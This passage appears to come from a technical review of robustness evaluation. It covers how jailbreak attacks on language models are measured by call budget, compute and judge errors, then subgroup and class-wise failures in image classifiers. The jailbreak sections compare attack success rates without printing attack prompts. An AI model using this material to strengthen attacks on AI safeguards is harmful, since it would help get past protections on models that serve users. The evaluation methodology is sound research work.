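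Kazdan and colleagues explicitly state that their method does not cover attacks in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, and Nguyen and colleagues say the same of the k-attempt formula. For such attacks, the evaluator should record the call at which each run first succeeds and draw the curve from those records. The formula still works for independent repetitions of the whole run. If a 20-call run achieves a goal 30% of the time, three fresh runs achieve it at least once 66% of the time. The formula does not justify using the first 20 calls of a single run to predict the result at call 200, because the calls within a run are not independent.

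### Unequal budgets

Researchers often compare attacks that have different budgets. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B using 50 harmful requests. An attack called rewriting succeeded on 64% of them and DeepInception on 32%, but rewriting could collect up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. They also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

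He et al. compared 11 attacks, each limited to 100 target calls per goal, and plotted success rate against the number of calls. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 200 HarmBench requests, the order of two well-known attacks, TAP and Best-of-N, reversed. TAP uses a second language model to revise its prompts, while Best-of-N keeps trying random variations.

| Attack | Success after 5 calls | Success after 100 calls | Average target calls |
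|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Best-of-N | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

With 200 requests, sampling error could explain much of the 4.5-point difference at 100 calls, but not the 17-point difference at five. Reporting only the 100-call figures would have hidden TAP's early advantage.

The last column averages the number of calls up to the first success, counting 100 if the attack never succeeds. This average equals the area under the curve of the share of surviving goals from 0 to 100 calls, for the same reason that the area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance. It therefore has the same weakness as other areas under curves. For example, Best-of-N needed more calls on average, even though it achieved more goals by the end.

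An evaluator also has to define an attempt, which may be a new variation of the request or another response to the same variation. Biroli shows that, on average, several responses to one variation are never more effective than the same number of responses to different variations. Two tests with 100 attempts per goal can therefore differ in strength, so a report should give both the number of variations and the number of responses.

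### Target calls or computing power

A count of target calls excludes the work an attacker does elsewhere. ReNeLLM, an attack that uses its own language model to rewrite requests, achieved 98.7% of goals on average across five targets with 3.9 target calls per goal, but it made many calls to its own model before calling the target. He et al. count these attacker calls separately and found that no attack of this type was the most efficient in both kinds of call at every success rate they examined.

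*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures all the work in an attack in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It plots the attack success rate against the average FLOPs spent per prompt, then summarises the curve by the compute needed to reach a chosen success rate (50% in its tests) and by the area under the curve.

He and colleagues object that outsiders cannot measure the FLOPs of a closed commercial model and that attacks with equal FLOPs may make very different numbers of target calls. This is a good reason to measure the budget in calls when a model runs on a company's servers, because the company can limit calls and watch for suspicious ones. It matters less for an open-weight model, which attackers can download and run on their own hardware. Computing power is then the main limit on their effort.

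### Cost-weighted scores

A cost-weighted score tries to combine success and effort in one number. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that every extra call gives the operator another chance to detect the attack. They score a failure as 0 and a success as

1 − c × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first, N is the largest number allowed and c is 0.2. A success on the first call scores 1, and one that uses the whole allowance scores 0.8.

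They applied the score to two attacks on three open models. GCG was allowed up to 250 steps, and the weighting lowered its success rates of 46% to 54% by 7.0 to 8.7 points. PAIR was allowed 20 steps, and the weighting lowered its success rates by 3.4 to 12 points. PAIR's weighted score was exactly four fifths of its success rate on every model (48% instead of 60% on one of them) because every run used all 20 steps. The weighting therefore added no information about differences between PAIR's runs.

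A discount of a fifth after 20 steps also means that N was PAIR's own limit, not one shared with GCG. Twenty extra steps lower the score of a successful PAIR run by 0.2 but would lower that of a successful GCG run by only about 0.001. If extra calls matter because an operator might notice them, the same number of calls should lower the score equally for every attack, which requires a common N. The choice of c is also arbitrary. Menon and Cheng sensibly recommend reporting the ordinary success rate next to the weighted score, but a curve of success rate against calls would be more useful, since readers could apply their own discounts to it.

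### Judge errors over repeated attempts

On any of these axes, the result depends on a judge's decision about each response. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts, even if the attacker had achieved none of them. A judge can therefore look accurate on single responses but be unusable for a test with many attempts.

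They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, 100 times each, with no attack applied. The success rate depended heavily on the method of judging:

| Method of judging | Requests with at least one success in 100 responses |
|---|---|
| Keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B following written scoring criteria | 50% |
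| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

Some responses that passed the keyword check were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a response counts as a success if it doesn't refuse but gives no useful help.

Biroli's data show how such errors distort the far end of the curve. Two automated judges, Granite and HarmBench's classifier, scored the same 4 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 10,000 for each of 400 requests. A blind manual check of 500 responses, with results weighted to represent the full set, found that 14% of Granite's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's were correct. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of 97 responses that Granite alone had flagged were harmful.

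Biroli estimates that Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to those hardest requests. At that rate, false flags alone would make 76% of these requests look successful within 100 attempts. Judge error therefore distorts the results most for the requests that determine any extrapolation. Granite eventually counted all 400 requests as successful, but 39 never succeeded when Biroli required both judges to agree.

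Requiring both judges to agree also means missing some harmful responses. Of 96 checked responses that both judges had passed as safe, 3 were harmful. That share is small, but the judges passed 3.8 million responses, so they may have missed many real successes. As a safeguard, a person can read the first response counted as a success for each goal, starting with the goals that took the most attempts. They can also read a smaller sample of unflagged responses to estimate how often the judge misses harm.

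### One success or every attempt

The usual measure counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter rule, which counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if the judge returns a harmful verdict on all k evaluations. If each verdict is independently harmful with probability p, the probability of counting a success is 1 − (1 − p)^k under the usual rule and p^k under the stricter one. With p = 0.5 and k = 10, these are 99.9% and 0.1%.

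In tests of four attacks on five models, moving from one evaluation to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR fell from 96% to 80%. Success rates did not fall when the judge's randomness was turned off, so the drop came from inconsistent judging rather than unreliable attacks. The test set had only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

The "any" rule gives the relevant risk when a single harmful answer is enough to cause damage. The "every" rule helps show whether a reported jailbreak can be reproduced, but it estimates an attacker's chances poorly. For example, if a judge correctly labels a harmful response 90% of the time, that response has only a 35% chance of being judged harmful ten times in a row. Turning off the judge's randomness avoids this problem but doesn't make the judge more accurate, because any mistake it makes on a response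 will recur each time it evaluates that response.

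## How an average hides a failing slice

Robust accuracy over a set of images and attack success over a set of goals are both averages over inputs. If a test set divides into slices that do not overlap, the aggregate at budget ε is

R(ε) = Σ w_s R_s(ε),

where R_s(ε) is the robust accuracy on slice s and w_s is that slice's share of the test set. A slice's weight therefore depends only on how many test inputs it contains, however much harm its failures do.

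Suppose that 5% of the inputs form a critical slice, and two models have these robust accuracies at the same budget:

| Model | Common inputs (95%) | Critical slice (5%) | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 66.75% |
| B | 66% | 60% | 65.7% |

A has the higher aggregate score but fails on almost the whole critical slice. In a test set of 2,000 inputs, A gets 76 more common inputs right than B but 55 fewer critical ones. A is the better choice only if an error on a critical input is less than about 1.4 times as bad as an error on a common one.

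### What an aggregate guarantees

For a given aggregate R, a slice with share w has its lowest possible score when the model gets every input outside the slice right. The aggregate is then (1 − w) + wR_s, so in general

R_s ≥ max(0, (R − (1 − w)) / w).

If a slice contains 5% of the inputs, an evaluator who knows only the aggregate robust accuracy can be sure the slice's accuracy is at least 50% only when the aggregate is at least 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5%, because accuracy on the other inputs could be 100%. Smaller slices require even higher aggregates.

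| Slice's share of the test set | Highest aggregate at which the slice could still score 0% | Aggregate that guarantees 50% on the slice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.5% |

Current models are far below these levels under attack. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, so it could fail on every image in a slice containing up to 26% of the images, which is more than two of the ten classes. This is the worst case, so an evaluator still has to measure the actual gaps between classes.

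Clean accuracy tightens the bound a little, because robust accuracy can't exceed it. If clean accuracy outside the 5% slice is 94%, an aggregate robust accuracy of 91.8% guarantees at least 50% on the slice, but only against the attacks the evaluator ran. Attacking the slice separately and reporting its score is much more practical than trying to reach such an aggregate.

### Slices that separate as the budget grows

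Clean accuracy on each slice is no substitute for robust accuracy on each slice, because it doesn't show how easily an attacker could break the inputs that the model gets right. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers that both have 100% clean accuracy on each of two groups of points. At one attack budget, an attacker can break 70% of one group and 30% of the other on the first classifier, but 30% of both groups on the second.

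They measured such gaps by drawing a robustness curve for each slice and comparing its area with that of the curve for all other inputs. They tested 151 slices from five image datasets on a linear classifier, for which they could calculate the distances exactly. Each of two attacks correctly identified whether a slice was more or less robust than the rest for 125 slices, while certified radii from randomized smoothing did so for 101.

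Nanda and colleagues trained neural networks to predict age groups from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. They measured robustness by randomized smoothing. On every trained network, predictions tended to be less robust for photographs labelled "Black" than for the rest, and more robust for those labelled "Asian". These measurements include differences in clean accuracy, so they do not show how much of each gap an attack creates. An evaluator can separate the attack's effect from differences in clean accuracy by plotting each slice's curve from ε = 0. Nanda and colleagues regard predicting age from faces as a flawed task and use it only to show that such gaps exist.

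### When test shares differ from use

Whether model A or B scores higher also depends on the test set's composition. They tie when the critical slice makes up about 6.8% of inputs. If it makes up 20% in actual use, A's aggregate accuracy falls to 57% and B's to 64.8%, although neither model's accuracy on either slice has changed. An attacker who can choose which inputs to attack may concentrate on the critical slice, where A is right 5% of the time and B 60%. Ordinary usage figures may therefore be a poor guide to which inputs attackers will target.

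In *Simpson's paradox*, one model has higher accuracy than another on every slice but lower aggregate accuracy. This can happen only if the two models' test sets contain the slices in different proportions. On the same test set, both aggregates weight the slices equally for each model, so the model that is better on every slice also has the higher aggregate.

| Model | Common inputs | Critical slice | Critical share of its test set | Aggregate |
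|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 72% | 20% | 40% | 51.2% |
| D | 70% | 15% | 5% | 67.25% |

C is better on both slices but appears 16 points worse because its test set contains eight times the share of critical inputs. This could happen when two developers each report results on their own data, or when an evaluator adds difficult cases between one year's test and the next. Using the same shares for both models corrects the comparison. With 5% critical inputs, C scores 69.4% and leads D by about two points. Readers can make this correction only if the developers publish their slice scores.

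### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Averages can hide serious failures even without an attacker. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They use *hidden stratification* to mean unrecognised subsets within a labelled class that can affect a model's performance. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition, and then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present.

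The model for detecting pneumothorax in X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The cases without a drain are the critical slice, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas a patient with a drain is already being treated.

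The published figures are not quite consistent. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains. If they compared both groups with the same disease-free X-rays, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. An overall AUC of 0.87 would fit a share of about 60%. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tabulates later annotations of the dataset's standard test images, which give 63%. This casts doubt on the reported share, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 remains large.

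Later studies found that models can avoid this failure, but many still don't. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did not do meaningfully worse on cases without drains, using a margin of 0.05. The lead author worked for the vendor, although Oakden-Rayner was a co-author. Only 65 of the simple pneumothorax cases had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison model trained without the extra labels, so it can't show that those labels prevented the problem.

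Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight pretrained image models on small pneumothoraces. They first trained only a simple classifier on top of each model. The best model detected 96.7% of cases with a chest tube, but none of the eight did better than guessing on cases without one. Retraining the whole network raised the best result without a tube to 72.0%. Before retraining, the model behind both of these best results had an AUC of 0.958 over all pneumothorax cases, which hid its failure on small ones without a tube.

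Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found that five of six models trained on X-rays and text detected pneumothorax better in cases with drains. The gaps were 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. The sixth model is weak evidence against this pattern, because it did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset. Pedersen and colleagues trained a classifier on MedCLIP, one of the five, and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But some of their drain labels came from an automatic system that had missed drains in three of the five images they inspected, so the size of MedCLIP's gap is uncertain.

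### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries because existing benchmarks contained mostly lighter-skinned people. The table shows the error rates from their tests in April and May 2017.

| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
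|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but 61% to 72% of the errors. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the benchmark reproduces the overall error rates for Microsoft and IBM, but gives 9.2% instead of 10.0% for Face++. The published Face++ totals would require an error rate of 9% to 10% for lighter-skinned women, so the reported 6.0% is probably a mistake, though the main finding does not depend on it.

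The choice of benchmark can also make a system look more accurate when it hasn't improved for any group. In IJB-A, a US government face dataset, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. If each group's error rate stayed the same, IBM's overall error on that mix would fall from 12.1% to about 5.1%, and Microsoft's from 6.3% to about 2.2%.

Poorer photographs of African politicians could have explained some of the difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa. Its parliament had consistent, high-resolution portraits of people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Photo quality therefore cannot account for the whole gap, although the test does not identify the cause.

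### Choosing the slices

An evaluator must decide which inputs belong to a slice before measuring it. The most direct method is to name slices in advance, based on known harms. In medicine, these might be untreated patients, a rare form of a disease or images from a particular scanner. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking such subsets in the test data. Naming slices before the test also prevents the evaluator from choosing them to suit the results. This method misses anything that nobody thought of or recorded, and a new treatment can make an old list incomplete.

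Crossing the named attributes can expose failures that are missed when each attribute is tested separately. Face++ had an error rate of 21.3% for women and 16.5% for darker-skinned people, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.7% of darker-skinned men. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 slices, so a test set of 10,000 images would average fewer than ten images per slice, and some slices would probably have none. The evaluator therefore has to choose which combinations to test, and crossing still can't expose a problem linked to an unrecorded attribute.

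Software can search combinations of recorded attributes for high error rates. Slice Finder, by Chung and colleagues, was an early tool for this. *CASPER* (2026) describes a later one, SliceTeller, which looks for frequent patterns in the attributes and the model's predictions, then removes redundant slices. The user sets how common a pattern must be, and a high threshold excludes rare slices while a low one can produce too many to review. Searching many slices also creates false alarms. If 1,000 slices were all equally robust, about 50 would still appear significantly worse at the usual 5% level. An evaluator should therefore confirm any suspicious slice on new inputs.

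When no recorded attribute identifies a slice, finding it requires examining the inputs. A person can read through the errors, which is how the radiologist discovered the missing drains. But a person may overlook rare or subtle patterns. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried simple clustering, which groups images that produce similar values inside the network. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of images in the cluster with more errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer. The same method barely separated the known subsets in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays.

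Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, combines the appearance of the images with the model's behaviour. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a version that works in three steps:

1. A separate pretrained model converts each image into a list of features, which the method then shortens.
2. The model under test predicts a probability for each class.
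3. A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar features and similar predictions. A setting controls how much the predictions count.

The original method also uses the correct labels when forming clusters. Bissoto and colleagues left the labels out so that the method could group unlabelled images after deployment. They formed the clusters on one set of images and measured accuracy on another. For a model that detects enlarged hearts, this version consistently found slices with less than 60% accuracy, while most slices were around 90%. Slicing by the 20 recorded attributes did not find groups this weak. The discovered slices did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so a doctor would still have to work out what the images had in common.

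In their most extreme result, the model was right on only 5% of a slice of 721 harmless and 17 malignant skin lesions, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. Because the method groups images partly by the model's predictions, the slice may consist largely of lesions that the model classified as malignant. Such a group would have low accuracy for any rare disease, even if its images had nothing else in common.

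Clustering has other weaknesses. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images. A scanner setting that causes errors may therefore leave little trace in the features used for clustering. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that clusters often lack a clear common property. Some newer methods address this by tagging images with descriptions and grouping them by tag, but they can miss a problem that no tag describes.

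*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a model that first predicts human-readable concepts and then bases its answer on them. It can separate slices where the model misjudges a concept from slices where it recognises every concept but the combination is rare. The first kind suggests that the model needs to recognise that concept better, and the second that it needs more examples of the combination. The method requires a suitable set of concepts and an additional trained model. For language models, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a few examples that people have assigned to slices and selects more for them to label. Its tests covered only toxic-text classification.

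None of these searches can find a group that is absent from the test set. A search over ordinary errors will also miss slices that fail only under attack. An evaluator can find those by searching for inputs that an attack breaks at the chosen budget, or for groups with unusually small minimal adversarial distances. A search shows where failures are common, but people must judge which failures are serious enough to justify a floor, so an evaluator should test the slices chosen because of known harms even if the search finds nothing unusual about them.

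## Gaps between classes in attacked image classifiers

Classes are the easiest slices to test because every test image already has a class label. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on each of several datasets, using standard adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They then attacked each network at the same budget with 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

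| Dataset | Average clean accuracy | Worst class, clean | Average robust accuracy | Worst class, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 63.3% | 51.4% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.3% | 6.0% | 28.2% | 0% |
| STL10, ten classes of larger photographs | 70.2% | 37.3% | 36.9% | 5.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 47.8% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 0% |

The best CIFAR-10 class had a robust accuracy of 74%, about 50 points above the worst. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so its worst class, which scored zero, could have a true robust accuracy of a few percent.

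A weak attack can overstate robust accuracy more for the worst class than for the average. When Pethick and colleagues switched to AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 model, average robust accuracy fell from 51.4% to 46.4%, while worst-class accuracy fell from 23.5% to 12.6%. Worst-class results also vary more between training runs. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for the worst class and 0.3 points for the average.

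### Standard and adversarial training compared

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images in every class, so a shortage of examples can't explain these gaps. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found gaps on six datasets, most of them balanced or nearly so, and with many network designs. The same classes tended to be weak across designs. On CIFAR-10, the patterns of strong and weak classes in any two designs had a cosine similarity above 0.93, where 1 means identical patterns. Changing the training settings made almost no difference.

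Adversarial training widened the gaps between classes on CIFAR-10. The worst class's clean accuracy was about 9 points below the average after standard training and about 30 points below after adversarial training.

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for a PreAct-ResNet18 network attacked with projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

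| CIFAR-10 class | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Share of correctly classified images that the attack broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 30% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 37% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 54% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 73% |

The gap in clean accuracy between cars and cats grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points, although the error rate roughly tripled for both classes. Clean accuracy explains only part of the gap under attack, because the attack also caused errors on a much larger share of the correctly classified cats than of the correctly classified cars.

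Whether adversarial training widens the gap in robust accuracy between classes depends on the budget. At 8/255, the network with standard training failed on every image in every class, so it had no gap. Pethick and colleagues tested a network with standard training at several budgets and found that its robust accuracy also differed between classes. They conclude that the inequality comes from the dataset, not from adversarial training.

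### Curves and scores for each class

Plotting a robustness curve for each class avoids this problem because it shows the gap at every budget. Nanda and colleagues drew such curves for the classes of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two face datasets, and in almost every case found classes or groups that were less robust than the rest.

*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) cites an earlier finding that training at a larger budget makes robustness more uneven between classes. Pethick and colleagues' results fit this finding. Their CIFAR-10 model trained and tested at 12/255 averaged 40.5% robust accuracy, with 9.3% on its worst class. On clean images, its worst class was 37 points below its average, compared with 19 points for the model trained at 8/255.

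*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compares classes without running an attack. It gives each correctly classified image a score proportional to the gap between the model's confidence in the right class and its highest confidence in any wrong class. Misclassified images score zero. Under certain assumptions, the score is a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to an error, and averaging it within each class gives one number per class. Of 17 published CIFAR-10 models, 13 had their lowest score on cats and the other four on dogs. Two of five ImageNet models had a class whose score rounded to zero.

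Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models have larger gaps between classes, but this depends on how one measures a gap. They describe Wu2020 as the fairest model and Augustin2020 as the most unequal.

| Model | Average score | Best class minus worst class | Worst class | Worst class as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.047 | 45% |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.218 | 45% |

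In relative terms, the worst classes are equally far behind, and Augustin2020's worst class scores twice as high as Wu2020's average. On these figures, Augustin2020 is the better choice for anyone who needs a minimum level of robustness in every class, even though it is the "most unequal" model. However, the two models have almost the same robust accuracy on RobustBench, 73.7% and 72.9%, so much of the difference in score probably reflects how confident each model is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose for models with poorly calibrated confidence.

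### Unequal spread

Xu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training sacrifices accuracy on classes whose images vary more. They prove this for linear classifiers and two normally distributed classes with different variances.

Suppose a narrow class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and an equally common wide class is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns every point below a threshold to the narrow class. An attacker with a budget of 1 can push each point one unit towards the threshold, which has the same effect as moving the centres to −1 and 1.

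| Threshold | Clean error, narrow / wide | Error under attack, narrow / wide | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34, which minimises average clean error | 4.8% / 12.1% | 25.5% / 25.1% | 25.3% |
| 0.24, which minimises average error under attack | 1.3% / 18.9% | 10.8% / 35.2% | 23.0% |

Moving the threshold towards the wide class gains more correctly classified examples from the narrow class than it loses from the wide class, because the narrow class is more tightly packed. Average accuracy improves by 2.3 percentage points, but the wide class does 10 points worse under attack.

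This shows that minimising average robust error can create a gap where there was almost none. The theory explains CIFAR-10 less convincingly. In the theory, adversarial training lowers the easier class's clean error, but in Xu and colleagues' own experiment the clean error on cars rose from 1.8% to 6.1%. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) also found no apparent correlation between a CIFAR-10 class's robust accuracy and how much its images vary.

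### Similar classes

Lee and colleagues instead attribute a class's weakness to how close it is to the other classes. They trained one classifier on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on the same cat images and four kinds of vehicle. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first classifier and the highest in the second, a difference that must come from the other classes.

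A second experiment paired birds with deer, horses and trucks in turn. The further the other class was from birds (measured inside a trained model), the better the classifier did on birds and the smaller the accuracy gap between the two classes. Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, those further from the others on average also tended to have higher robust accuracy. Distance between classes is the best supported of the explanations for gaps on balanced datasets.

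Benz and colleagues reached a similar view by examining the errors of a model with standard training. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five, and most of the model's mistakes were within a group, such as the one containing babies, boys, girls, men and women. For a driving system, mistaking a boy for a man may be harmless, but mistaking him for an object could be fatal. Class-wise accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so an evaluator should also report which wrong labels the attack produces.

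### Unequal numbers of examples

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a theory for datasets with a rare class, using two classes with equal spread, one R times as common as the other. The theory covers the clean accuracy of robust classifiers and explicitly excludes gaps in robust accuracy.

In one dimension, with centres at −η and η and standard deviations of 1, the best threshold for clean accuracy moves towards the rare class by log R / (2η). The best threshold against an attacker with budget ε moves further, by log R / (2(η − ε)). The attacker in effect brings the classes closer together, so the classifier relies more on which class is common.

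Hu and colleagues give an example with 4 strong features, 48 weak ones and a common class about 7.4 times as frequent as the rare one. The best standard classifier misclassifies less than 0.1% of each class. The best robust classifier must ignore the weak features because the attacker can reverse them. It misclassifies half of the rare class but still less than 0.1% of the common class.

When the classes are equally common, log R is zero and the theory predicts no gap, so it can't explain the CIFAR results. The theory does suggest the gap could be larger when the critical class is also rare, as some diseases are. That prediction is less certain for data with many extreme values, where Hu and colleagues found that imbalance has a different effect.

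### Shrinking regions in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing has a similar problem. It returns the most common prediction over noisy copies of an input, so it can assign inputs from a class with a small region to neighbouring classes. Suppose one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line and another class occupies the rest. With noise of σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier assigns almost the whole interval to the first class. With σ = 1.4 it assigns about half, and with σ = 1.5 it never predicts that class, because even at the centre most noisy copies fall outside the interval.

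*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2021) proved that bounded regions shrink in this way and measured the effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with noise.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on the worst class | Accuracy on the best class | Mean certified radius of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
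| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |

These are accuracies without an attack, so certified accuracy on the worst class can only be lower. Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 roughly triples the mean radius of the images the classifier gets right, but lowers accuracy by 47 points on the worst class and 21 points on the best. Training with noise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed with σ = 0.50 a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, more than three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of zero.

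### Reweighting classes

The simplest remedy is to weight errors on weak classes more heavily in training. With ten equally common classes, each normally has a weight of 0.10 in the average loss. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, varied the weight of the cat class in CIFAR-10 and divided the remaining weight equally among the other classes. They trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions under attack.

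Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by only 0.09% (apparently percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper). Some of that gain came from correcting the starting weight of 0.05, which was half the normal one. Raising the weight further to 0.25 lowered both accuracies. Worst-class accuracy probably fell because another class had become the weakest.

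Benz and colleagues adjusted the class weights automatically after each pass through the training data, adding 0.05 for every class below the average accuracy and subtracting 0.05 for every class above it. Under attack, accuracy on the worst class went from more than 30 points below the average to about 15. But average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, while robust accuracy on cats rose by only about 7 points, so more than half of the reduction in the gap came from the lower average.

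They also tried fixed weights to protect a single important class, this time measuring clean accuracy. Giving cats 10 times the normal weight raised accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 84.1% and lowered overall accuracy from 92.9% to 90.8%. At 100 times the normal weight, accuracy on cats reached 97.0% and overall accuracy fell to 60.9%. A model can score well on one class by predicting that label too often, so false positives need checking too.

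Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning, sets a limit on how far any class's error may exceed the average, for example 5 points. It splits robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of images that the model gets right until an attacker changes them. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Measure both kinds of error for each class on held-out images.
2. Where a class exceeds the limit on clean error, increase the weight of that error.
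3. Where a class exceeds the limit on boundary error, increase its weight, enlarge the perturbation budget used to train that class, or do both.

The larger training budget was important. When Xu and colleagues increased only the weight of boundary errors on deer, those errors fell but clean errors rose.

### Optimising for the worst class

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average. Sagawa and colleagues proposed the best-known version for predefined groups, which here are the classes. All classes start with equal weights. After each training step, the algorithm multiplies each class's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the class's current loss and η controls how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them in the next step. With only two classes, η = 0.1 and losses that stay at 0.8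 and 0.4, the weights are 60% and 40% after 10 steps, and 88% and 12% after 50.

*Class-focused online learning* (CFOL), which Pethick and colleagues developed, changes how often the model sees each class:

1. Draw a class at random from the current probabilities, then draw one of its images.
2. Attack the image and train the model on the result.
3. Divide the loss by the probability of drawing that class, so that rarely drawn classes still get a fair estimate.
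4. Increase the class's probability according to this estimate.
5. Mix the new probabilities half and half with equal ones.

With ten classes, the last step keeps every probability between 5% and 55%, so training always includes the easier classes. Pethick and colleagues show that CFOL and the group DRO update have the same effect on average. In their CIFAR-10 tests, CFOL reached a robust accuracy of 32.0% on the worst class and 50.1% on average. A version that reweighted the classes, as group DRO does, reached 31.0% and 49.6%.

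Li and Liu's *worst-class adversarial training* (WAT) also uses exponential weights but bases them on each class's accumulated loss on held-out images. It treats the average loss as an eleventh class, so the average can gain weight too. At the end, it keeps the version of the model with the best result on its worst class.

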